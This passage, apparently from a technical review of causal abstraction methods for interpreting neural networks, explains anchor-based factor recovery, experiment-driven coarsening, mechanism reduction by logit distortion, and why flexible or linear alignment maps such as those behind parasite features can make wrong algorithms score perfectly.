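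To recover Q and R from A, Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has two kinds of anchor. An in-anchor is an input to that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a variable that only that factor affects. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which variables are anchors.

### Factoring a matrix by hand

Suppose seven variables have the following direct effects on one another. The table omits the columns for X₁, X₂ and X₃, which no variable affects, and the rows for X₅ and X₇, which have no effect on the others.

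| Cause | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ | X₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We look for minimal rows, which do not contain all the 1s of any row with fewer 1s. The row for X₂ has all the 1s of the row for X₁ and one more, so it is not minimal. The other four rows are minimal, and two of them are identical, which leaves three distinct minimal rows. Each lists the effects of one factor, so there are three factors.

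The columns work in the same way. The column for X₅ contains the column for X₄, so it is not minimal. The columns for X₄, X₆ and X₇ are minimal, and each lists the inputs of one factor. To match inputs with effects, we note that the column for X₄ must belong to the factor that affects X₄, and so on. The result is:

| Factor | Inputs | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | X₁, X₂ | X₄, X₅ |
| Z₂ | X₂, X₃ | X₅, X₆ |
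| Z₃ | X₄, X₆ | X₇ |

The coarse graph has an arrow from Z₁ to Z₃ because Z₁ affects X₄, which is an input to Z₃. It also has an arrow from Z₂ to Z₃, through X₆. A constructive abstraction could not have these coarse variables, because it would have to assign X₂ to a single group.

The rules of the coarse model come from substituting one set of rules into the other. Suppose X₄ = Z₁ + U₄, X₆ = Z₂ + U₆ and Z₃ = X₄ + X₆. The coarse rule is then

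Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + U₄ + U₆.

Setting X₄ to 10 changes the rule to Z₃ = 10 + Z₂ + U₆, so a hard intervention on one detailed variable replaces only part of the factor's rule. With this intervention map, Saulus and colleagues prove that the coarse model is always a uniform transformation of the detailed one. They go through the factors in causal order and show that the two models agree on each, given the same exogenous inputs.

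Shared inputs make it harder to control one factor at a time. Changing X₂ affects both Z₁ and Z₂, but changing the in-anchor X₁ affects only Z₁ and anything downstream of it.

### Why anchors make the answer unique

An in-anchor feeds only one factor, so its row in A matches that factor's effects. A variable that feeds several factors has a row that combines their effects. That row cannot be minimal, because each factor has an out-anchor that no other factor affects, so the combined row has more 1s than the row of any one of those factors. The minimal rows are therefore exactly those of the in-anchors, and the minimal columns are those of the out-anchors. Any other factorization with anchors must give these same rows and columns, so it can differ only in how it numbers the factors.

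Saulus and colleagues also give a matrix that no set of factors with anchors can produce:

| Cause | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We could explain this matrix with one factor per cause, where each factor affects two variables, or with one factor per effect, where each factor has two inputs. Both use three factors, and the matrix gives us no reason to prefer one. The first has no out-anchors, because two factors affect each variable, and the second has no in-anchors.

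The uniqueness theorem applies once A is known. To learn A from data, Saulus and colleagues also assume that every factor has at least two inputs and that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones. With the usual assumption that causal effects do not cancel out, the data determine the direction of every arrow.

The connections do not fully determine the factors' values. Doubling or cubing a factor changes nothing if the rules that use it reverse the change. If every factor is a linear function of its inputs, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined. For example, suppose Z₁ = X₁ + X₂. It cannot be replaced by X₁ + 2X₂. The states (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give Z₁ = 3, so they have the same effect on X₄. But X₁ + 2X₂ is 5 in the first state and 4 in the second, so its rule for X₄ would have to give the same result for 5 and 4. By the same argument with other states,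 the rule would have to give the same result for every value, and the factor would then have no effect on X₄.

### Learning factors from measurements

The training method, which Saulus and colleagues call UCAD, learns the graph and the rules together. For every pair of a variable and a factor, it learns how likely the variable is to be an input, an effect or neither. It samples graphs from these probabilities, computes the factors from their inputs, and predicts each variable from the factors that affect it. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the measurements, leaving out any variable while someone is intervening on it. It also imposes three constraints:

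- The graph has no cycles.
- Every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor.
- The number of connections stays below a limit that the researcher chooses.

In a neural network, the first constraint is simpler because the inputs to a factor must all lie in earlier layers than its effects. Saulus and colleagues prove that improving the training objective lowers an upper bound on the abstraction's average error, as long as there is a limit to how much the learned rules can magnify small differences.

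They first tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. The training data included interventions. To score a result, they paired each learned factor with a true one and averaged the absolute correlations. Over 13 experiments in which the factors are theoretically recoverable up to scale and zero point, the average score was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

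That score should be compared with a baseline well above zero, because even a mixture of the right factors correlates with each of them. For six of the experiments, Saulus and colleagues also report scores after randomly rotating the true or the learned factors, which mixes them together. The rotated factors scored between 0.58 and 0.70, while the unrotated learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. In the weakest case, the two scores were only 0.05 apart (0.73 against 0.68). The researchers also trained 60 models for each simulated graph and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. They report that both the results and the best settings varied considerably.

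When none of the rules were linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The theory predicts this drop, since the method may then recover a factor in a distorted form. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.79 for systems with 64 variables and 0.70 for those with 16.

### Networks that test divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 from the last digit and divisibility by 3 from the sum of the digits. UCAD received each network's 96 activations for new numbers and searched for three factors.

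The factors matched the relevant concepts with an average score of 0.72 on the measure that allows non-linear relationships, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, so all five networks probably compute something close to that concept. The evidence was weaker for divisibility by 6 (0.55) and divisibility by 3 (0.32). The average of 0.72 presumably also includes the digit sum, because the scores for divisibility by 2, 3 and 6 would average less than that even if divisibility by 2 had a perfect score.

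The low figure for divisibility by 3 has at least two possible explanations, and Saulus and colleagues could not tell which is correct. UCAD may have missed the relevant factor, or the networks may use a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

UCAD found the factors without a proposed algorithm, but the researchers needed a list of concepts to interpret them. Such a list is much harder to write for a task like protein folding. Users also have to give UCAD the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues have not studied what happens if that number is wrong.

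The scores are correlations, as in probing. Unlike a probe, the method also places each factor in a learned causal graph, but the experiment did not test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as the coarse model predicts. Saulus and colleagues leave such steering experiments to future work. For example, one could shift the activations so that the factor for divisibility by 2 changes from its value for an even number to its value for an odd one, then check whether the network stops classifying multiples of 6 as divisible.

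### Choosing the coarse model that keeps the most variation

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, also search without a target or a proposed model. Their low-level models are linear, the interventions are shifts, and each detailed variable belongs to at most one coarse variable. They use a consistency loss based on the KL divergence, as targeted causal reduction does, but several coarse models can usually satisfy it.

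A small system shows why. Suppose X₁ and X₂ affect two other variables only through their sum:

X₃ = (X₁ + X₂) + noise
X₄ = 2(X₁ + X₂) + noise

Let Y₁ be X₁ + X₂. The second coarse variable could be X₃, X₄ or X₃ + X₄, with coarse rules that multiply Y₁ by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. These choices and all other weighted sums of X₃ and X₄ respond correctly to every shift, so they all have zero consistency loss.

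Zhu and colleagues therefore add more terms to the loss. One resembles principal component analysis, which loses as little detail as possible. If the noise in X₃ and X₄ is independent and equally strong, principal component analysis gives X₃ + 2X₄. If the factor of 2 in the second rule were 1, the result would be X₃ + X₄. In their experiments too, the preferred abstraction depended on the strengths of the causal effects.

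A rule like this makes the choice definite, but the direction with the most variation is not always the most useful. A detailed variable can vary a lot without affecting anything the researcher cares about. Changing its units also changes its variance, so principal component analysis may then select a different coarse variable.

### Grouping variables by the experiments that affect them

*Coarsening Causal DAG Models* (Madaleno, Misra and Markham, 2026) presents a method in which the available experiments determine how detailed the coarse model is. Two variables belong to the same group if they have the same intervened ancestors. A variable's intervened ancestors are the variables that can influence it and were intervened on, including the variable itself if it was intervened on.

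In one of their examples, variables 1 and 2 affect 3, and 3 affects 4. One experiment intervenes on 1 and another on 2. Variable 1 responds only to the first experiment and variable 2 only to the second, while 3 and 4 respond to both. The coarse graph therefore has three groups, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, with arrows from the first two to the third.

Other experiments on the same system would give other groups:

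| Variables that someone intervenes on | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3, 4}, {2} |
| 1 and 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 1, 2 and 3 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 1, 2 and 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

Only an experiment on 4 can separate 3 from 4, because 4 also responds to an intervention on 3. With a single experiment on 1, the method merges a cause with its effects.

Madaleno and colleagues prove that data from undisturbed and interventional runs determine both the groups and the arrows between them, even if the researcher doesn't know which variables each intervention targeted. The proof assumes that every intervention changes the distribution of everything downstream of it, and that the only independences between groups are those the coarse graph implies. These assumptions need not hold for the detailed variables, so effects may cancel within a group.

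Their algorithm, RePaRe, starts with all the variables in one group. For each variable and experiment, it tests whether the variable's average differs from that in undisturbed runs. If members of a group responded to different experiments, it splits the group. It then tests which of the new groups have arrows to or from others, using the correlations that remain after accounting for other possible causes. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. Comparing averages would miss an intervention that only makes a variable more erratic, but the researchers note that a more general test can be used instead.

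The researchers applied the algorithm to a light tunnel, a laboratory device with controllable lights, rotating polarizers and sensors, whose true causal graph is known. Given 20 variables and separate data for each colour and polarizer intervention, the algorithm recovered all eight groups. One group contained the sensor readings that responded only to colour, and another contained those that responded to both colour and polarizer angle. A third contained six variables that no intervention affected. The algorithm found 80% of the arrows between groups and added no false ones. When the researchers pooled the experiments into two types, colour and polarizer, the coarse graph had only four groups and the algorithm found half the arrows.

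In simulations with 10 variables, accuracy improved with more data and fell with more interventions, which require finer distinctions. Systems with over 50 variables needed more than 10,000 samples per experiment to maintain accuracy. Computation remained fast, so the main burden in practice is collecting data.

RePaRe learns groups and arrows, but it does not compress a group into a single number. In the four-variable example, the coarse variable {3, 4} is still a pair of values. A researcher who wants one number for the group has to choose a state map, and that number can then be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol.

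*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (2025) studies a similar limit for hidden variables observed only indirectly. The data are pairs of observations made before and after a random, unknown intervention. Earlier work showed that such pairs can reveal the complete hidden causal model if interventions target every hidden variable individually. That is unrealistic for many systems, so the paper allows interventions that change several hidden variables at once and calculates how detailed a model the available interventions can identify.

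### Modules in generative models

Madaleno and colleagues group variables by what affects them. One can also group the parts of a system by what they affect. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) does this for networks that generate data, by swapping the activations of internal channels (the parallel outputs of a layer) between samples. The swap is an interchange intervention, but it produces a new sample, such as an image, and there is no proposed algorithm to give a correct output for comparison.

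Suppose a network generates faces, and we swap a channel's values between two of them. If swapping either of two channels changes only the hair, and swapping a third changes only the background, the first two channels belong in one module and the third in another. Such modules are candidates for coarse variables, but a complete coarse model also needs rules for how those variables influence one another. In addition, a swap that changes only the hair in one pair of faces might change something else in another pair.

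### Replacing units of a trained network

A network's own units can also serve as the coarse variables if a researcher removes enough of the others. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) connects this idea to pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less computation to run. The method keeps some units in a layer and replaces each of the others with a constant or an affine function of the kept units (a weighted sum plus a constant). The maps between the two networks need no training, because the state map reads off the activations of the kept units and an intervention on a kept unit corresponds to the same intervention in the smaller network.

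The replacements do not need to remain as separate steps. Suppose the next layer computes

u = 2a₁ + 3a₂ + 1,

and we replace a₂ with the constant 0.5. The rule becomes u = 2a₁ + 2.5. If we instead replace a₂ with 0.5a₁ + 0.1, it becomes u = 3.5a₁ + 1.3. In both cases, a smaller network computes exactly what the modified one does.

The next task is to decide which units to replace. Asiaee uses the effect on the logits, which are the scores that a network gives each possible answer before converting them into probabilities. If unit j affects the logits through a column of weights Wⱼ, replacing its activation aⱼ with a constant c changes them by Wⱼ(c − aⱼ). The average squared change is smallest when c is the unit's average activation, and it then equals

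Var(aⱼ) × ‖Wⱼ‖².

This is the logit-distortion score. The first term is the variance of the unit's activation, and the second is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The method removes the units with the lowest scores. The formula is exact for the last hidden layer, but in earlier layers it uses the effect on the next layer to approximate the effect on the logits.

An existing method, variance-based pruning, removes the units with the lowest variance. The two methods can disagree:

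| Unit | Variance | Sum of squared weights | Logit-distortion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Variance-based pruning removes B first, although removing it changes the logits far more than removing A does.

The score treats each unit separately, so adding scores can badly misestimate the effect of removing several units together. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the same outgoing weights, and each has a score of 1. Removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one, so the squared change is 4, although the scores add up to 2. If their outgoing weights were opposite, the changes would cancel and the squared change would be 0. Asiaee measured large interactions of this kind in an image classifier. For a related score based on the task loss, recalculating the scores halfway through the removal raised interchange agreement from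 58% to 61%.

### From logit distortion to interchange accuracy

Small changes in the logits do not always change the top answer. Suppose the top answer leads the runner-up by 1 and no logit changes by more than 0.4. In the worst case, the top logit falls by 0.4 and the runner-up's rises by 0.4, which leaves a lead of 0.2. The two networks can therefore give different top answers only if the original lead was small or some logit changed a lot.

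Asiaee turns this into a bound on IIA, which here measures how often the reduced network gives the same top answer as the original after matching interchanges. Let D₂ be the average over interchanges of the squared changes, summed over all the logits, and let M(t) be the share of interchanges after which the original network's lead is at most t. For every positive ε,

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D₂/ε².

The last term limits how often some logit changes by more than ε, because frequent large changes would make the average D₂ large. If the lead is always at least γ, we can let ε approach γ/2, which gives

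IIA ≥ 1 − 4D₂/γ².

With D₂ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the two networks must agree at least 96% of the time. If 10% of interchanges leave a lead of 1 or less, the first formula guarantees only 86%. With D₂ = 0.25 and γ = 1, the guarantee falls to 0, though actual agreement may be high.

The researcher has to measure D₂ under the interchanges the claim covers. Adding up the removed units' scores is not enough, because the sum ignores interactions between the units and the scores come from ordinary inputs. The bound also concerns agreement between two networks, not between a network and a hand-written algorithm.

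### The rescaling test

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. We can multiply such a unit's activation by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. If we do this to unit A with 0.1, its variance falls from 4 to 0.04 and its sum of squared outgoing weights rises from 0.01 to 1. Its logit-distortion score stays at 0.04, but A now has lower variance than B, so variance-based pruning removes A instead of B.

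Asiaee tested this on two image classifiers by multiplying each unit in a layer by a random number between 0.01 and 100. Each method selected half of the units to keep, once before this rescaling and once after. He measured the overlap between the two selections as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. For a small network that sorts images into ten classes, the overlap was 0.35 for variance-based pruning and 1.0 for logit distortion. Two random halves would have an overlap of about one third, because they share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters.

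The perfect result follows from the formula, so the experiment mainly shows how badly the other method can fail. Ordinary training does not multiply units by random numbers over such a wide range, and without rescaling the two methods perform similarly. The test is still relevant to interpretation because a coarse model of a computation should not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Agreement after interchanges

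Asiaee compared the reduced and original networks by swapping each kept unit with a probability of one half, without further training. The table gives the IIA for the ten-class network:

| Units kept | Logit distortion | Variance | Random choice | Affine replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.388 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.538 | 0.282 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.378 | 0.217 |

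Logit distortion's advantage over variance was not statistically significant at the first two sizes. Both methods did clearly better than a random choice. On a network with 100 classes, logit distortion gave 0.628, 0.369 and 0.159, so keeping a quarter of the units preserved little of the original behaviour under interchanges.

Affine replacement did worst, even though it is the most flexible option and includes constant replacement as a special case. Asiaee suggests that it can overfit the sample of inputs used to choose the replacements, or fit a measure that doesn't carry over to interchanges.

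The smaller networks look much better when judged by accuracy on the original task than by agreement with the original network after interchanges. When a layer of 512 units in a network that recognises handwritten digits was halved using logit distortion, the smaller network still classified 98% of images correctly, but it agreed with the original after only 78% of interchanges.

Further training can hide the difference between good and bad choices of units. In another experiment, Asiaee removed units from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, and trained the reduced networks for ten more rounds. Every selection method produced a network with accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.6%. The highest accuracy, 85.3%, came from keeping a random quarter of the units. The network recovered from almost any selection during training, so its final accuracy did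 not show which units the original network relied on.

### Whether a smaller network is easier to understand

Reducing a layer from 256 units to 128 leaves 128 unnamed variables. Each may still respond to a mixture of features and affect every answer. The reduced network is a causal model with fewer variables, but a person may understand it no better than the original.

The two-neuron adder shows that even an exact reduction can be uninformative. Its neurons are h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and its output is h₁. The neuron h₂ has an outgoing weight of zero, so its logit-distortion score is zero and the method removes it. The smaller network matches the original exactly, but it is the trivial model, whose only internal variable is the final answer.

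Asiaee also tested the method on a network trained to compute whether exactly one of two statements is true: "x₁ and x₂ are both 1" and "at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1". A person could describe this task with two intermediate variables, one for each statement. The method reduced a layer of 64 units to 32, with an IIA of 0.93, or to 16, with an IIA of 0.81. At these sizes, variance-based pruning scored 0.92 and 0.83, and random selection scored 0.79 and 0.71.

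Asiaee interprets this result as recovering the structure of the task. However, the scores measure agreement with the original network, not whether any kept unit or combination of units represents either statement. Even the smallest version had 16 units, while the description needs only two variables. A researcher could use distributed alignment search to look for the two statements among those units, but would have to propose the statements first.

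## Why good agreement may not single out a model

Even if a researcher ran distributed alignment search on those 16 units and found both statements with a perfect score, the network might not compute either of them. A flexible enough alignment map can find variables that a network does not use, and even a simple map can fit several rival algorithms to the same layer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of the first problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They show that, under five premises, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. Wrong algorithms then also reach an IIA of 100%, so IIA can't distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong ones.

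### The five premises

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables gets its own coordinate, causes come in earlier layers than their effects, and every layer has a coordinate to spare.
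5. The network solves the task.

### A map that contains the algorithm's answers

A network that adds three digits has a thousand possible inputs, which we can number by reading the digits as a single number, so that (1, 2, 3) is input 123. Each input produces different activations, so there is an alignment map under which two coordinates of a hidden layer both equal the input's number. The first coordinate will stand for the algorithm's intermediate variable, and the second is spare.

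An interchange intervention copies the first coordinate from the source and leaves the second alone:

| Run | Coordinates | Answer if the program adds a + b first | Answer if it adds b + c first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 123, 123 | 6 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 7) | 457, 457 | 16 | 16 |
| Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 7) | 457, 123 | 12 | 13 |
| Base (4, 5, 7), source (1, 2, 3) | 123, 457 | 10 | 9 |

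No ordinary run produces the pair 457, 123, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. To make the network implement the first program, we pick activations that make it answer 12, or 13 for the second program. The third premise guarantees that suitable activations exist. Small changes to them don't alter the network's top answer, so there are infinitely many, and each of the 999,000 mixed pairs can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

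For an algorithm with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of any variable from that coordinate. The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's outputs for every interchange, and the network only needs to be able to produce each output somehow.

### How realistic the premises are

The first premise holds for text and digital images, but not for the equality task, whose inputs are lists of real numbers. The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer stores only finitely many values, although a layer of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can still have up to 2¹²²⁸⁸ different states.

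For the second premise, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight had exactly one particular value, which has probability zero. The proof does not cover trained weights, so they also compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs in small networks trained on the equality task. They found no two the same in any of ten repetitions, but the distance between the closest activations shrank from about 0.085 to 0.0003 by the third layer. A map would need extreme precision to use the information that still separates those inputs.

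The two-neuron adder violates the second premise, so researchers could not find b + c there with any map. Even when any map is allowed, they can refute an algorithm if a layer has discarded information the algorithm needs.

Language models with large vocabularies may violate the third premise, because they might be unable to rank some words as the most likely prediction. Earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite found this possible in theory but rare in practice. The fourth premise excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers, such as a program that adds twenty numbers one at a time when the network has three hidden layers.

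The last premise matters less than it seems, because a network that gets an input wrong also fails the test when that input is both base and source. But such pairs are rare in a random sample, and a network that can't do the task can still score almost 100%.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The first is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, so they searched only for the best group of neurons. The second is an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search. The third is a reversible network, which divides the activations into halves x and y. Each layer adds a trainable function of y to x, then adds a function of the new x to y. Subtracting the same terms in the opposite order recovers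 the original values, however complicated the functions are.

On the equality task, orthogonal maps gave the familiar, substantial drop in IIA in the third layer for the two hypotheses about matching pairs. This drop had seemed to show where the network combines its two comparisons. It disappeared with a more flexible map, a reversible network of ten layers, which gave IIA close to 100% in all three layers.

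In networks with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would score about 50%. The map was scored on new inputs, so it had not simply memorised its training examples.

One hypothesis, that the first layer stores the identity of the first object, scored near 50% with every map the researchers tried, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When they trained the reversible network on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million examples, it scored no higher than 55%, even on its training data. The network was probably too small to represent the map that the proof describes.

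In the second task, indirect object identification, a prompt introduces two people and ends just before the name of the one who receives something, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

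Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the reversible network aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even before the models were trained. The largest model started to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost 100% at every stage. In one of five other training runs of this model, the same approach found no alignment, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

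### Restricting the map to linear functions

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, because a linear map cannot send every mixed pair wherever we choose.

Sutter and colleagues' best evidence for this remedy comes from networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to evaluate (p and q) or (q and r), where p, q and r each state that two objects are equal. This is equivalent to q and (p or r). One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", and the other computes q and "p or r". The researchers used interchange intervention training to build one of these algorithms into a network's second layer, then tested both:

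| Map | IIA of the built-in algorithm | IIA of the rival, first network | IIA of the rival, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or orthogonal | About 100% | About 75% | About 65% |
| Reversible network | About 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, and the flexible map could not. But training had placed the variables in separate neurons, the arrangement simple maps find best. The experiment doesn't show that simple maps would succeed in a network that stores its variables in a curved or tangled form.

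Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that no important variable is represented non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that question this assumption, including one in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker evidence for the assumption than it sounds, because most searches have used linear maps and would have missed a non-linear variable. Neuroscientists, who often use linear regression to relate brain recordings to models, also disagree about the assumption. Critics have called arbitrary linear maps both too permissive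 and too restrictive.

### Linear maps that link unrelated directions

A linear map can also produce misleading results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

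Let g be this neuron, with the value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the activation that determines the verb, so that the model chooses "are" when n is positive and "is" when it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now re-express the two activations as

z = g
w = n − 2g.

This map is linear and invertible, since n = w + 2z. For "man", z is −1 and w is 1. If we copy z = 1 from "woman" and keep w, then n becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the model outputs "are". The map links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, which makes z appear to be a gender feature that controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

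The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction of each kind and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Rotations are safer because they can't stretch a small difference into a large one. In the example, a rotation by 45° moves n only from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to change the verb. But if g were −3 and 3, the same rotation would move n to 2. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, which removes some parasite features but not all.

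The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a variable through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was plural. Such a variable is implausible in a competent model of English, so the result is mostly a warning that good agreement may not single out a causal model.

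The more worrying case is the carry in two-digit addition, a plausible variable that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes. The new map controlled the carry in Llama-3.1-8B much better than a rotation did. Three further checks suggest that Llama does not use the variable it found:

- The researchers set the two coordinates to many different values and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, subject number controlling verb number, the two directions could coincide.
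- Removing both coordinates reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.
- The same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10.

The last check is the most informative, because a real carry always adds 10. The removal test is less conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts, as McGrath and colleagues found. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use the two coordinates.

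The definition of a parasite feature also has a gap. Such a feature links directions that are "causally independent" in the model, but the paper explains this only informally. It offers two signs of independence: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not change the effect of the other. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but it is much harder to tell whether two aspects of addition are unrelated in a model, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

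### Demanding generalisation

A map that stores a table of answers should fail on inputs outside the table. In the first experiments with indirect objects, the test sentences were new but used names from the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the reversible network failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and an orthogonal map did reasonably well.

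This test separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, but it requires the researcher to know which change to the inputs will expose a false alignment. Here, that took new names, not just new sentences. Passing such a test also doesn't settle which algorithm a trained network uses. In the experiment with p, q and r, the test objects were new random vectors, and the flexible map still fitted both algorithms.

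### Charging for complexity

Another option is to accept non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. As the largest Pythia model learned to identify indirect objects, maps with one or two layers eventually matched the eight-layer map, and an orthogonal map came close by the end of training. A researcher could take this as a sign that the model had begun to represent the variable itself.

It is hard to decide how much to penalise a map for complexity. Suppose a linear map scores 85% and an eight-layer map scores 100%. If we subtract one point for each of the eight layers, the complex map scores higher, 92 to 85. If we subtract three points per layer, it scores lower, 76 to 85. Researchers who study probes had the same debate and never agreed on a penalty. Some measured the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and others compared each probe with one trained on random labels to see how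 much it could memorise.

An untrained copy of the network provides a similar comparison for alignment maps. If a map scores 95% on the trained network and 90% on the untrained one, most of the score comes from the map. The comparison assumes that training does not merely make the activations easier for a map to exploit. *Parasite Features* gives a reason to doubt this assumption. A direction that separates inputs by gender may be much clearer in a trained network even if the network never uses gender to choose a verb.

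### Fixing the map beforehand

A researcher who chooses the map first can't adjust it to fit the hypothesis. Mechanism reduction fixes the map in this way by taking its coarse variables directly from the units it keeps. This requires assuming where the variables are. On the equality task, the identity map generally had the lowest scores, although training had given the network what it needed to compare both pairs. A low score with a fixed map may only mean that the network spreads a variable over several neurons.

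A compromise is to learn the map in one setting and test it in another without further training. Feucht and colleagues did this by copying activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. Training used no labels for these mixed swaps, so the map could not have been fitted to them. Such tests are possible only when two tasks share a variable.

### Several explanations of one layer

Non-uniqueness remains even when every map is a rotation and every score is perfect. Suppose a layer keeps a, b and c in three separate neurons, and the output neuron adds them all in one step. Three programs might describe this network, each with a different partial sum. To test one, we rotate the layer so that one coordinate holds the proposed sum, then swap it. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the results are:

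| Proposed sum | Activations after the swap | Output | Program's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | (1, 5.5, 6.5) | 13 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| a + c | (4.5, 2, 6.5) | 13 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

All three programs predict correctly for every pair of inputs, but the network never computes any of these sums. Each sum also has a second possible location, because swapping the neurons for both of the numbers being added gives the same output as swapping their sum. This small layer therefore has at least six explanations whose predictions are all correct.

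In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of small networks. They found that several algorithms could align with one network, and that one algorithm could align with different subspaces of it. The formal definitions also allow this ambiguity. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation does not specify where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. A constructive abstraction does, but a network may have more than one. Additional assumptions can sometimes make the answer unique, as anchors do for hidden factors.

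The six explanations do not contradict one another, because each correctly predicts the effect of a different edit. A researcher who only wants to change the answer can use any of them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network adds a and b before it adds c. Evidence for that order requires a layer that has kept a + b but lost the separate values of a and b. The two-neuron adder has such a layer, and only one of the three programs fits it.

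Finding only one alignment would not be enough either, because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues note, a unique alignment between an algorithm and a network can still be parasitic.

### Models that agree only on the tested inputs

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a coarse model that passes every test and names the wrong cause. A simple system with this problem has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal:

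| | Detailed model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | A = x₁ | V = x₂ |
| Output | Y = A | Y = V |

We match V with A. Whenever we copy A from a source input, the copied value is the source's x₁, which equals its x₂, so the two models always give the same output. Setting A and V to the same value also gives equal outputs. But on the input (0, 1), the detailed model returns 0 and the coarse one returns 1. In the coarse model, the second input causes the output, although it has no effect on the real system.

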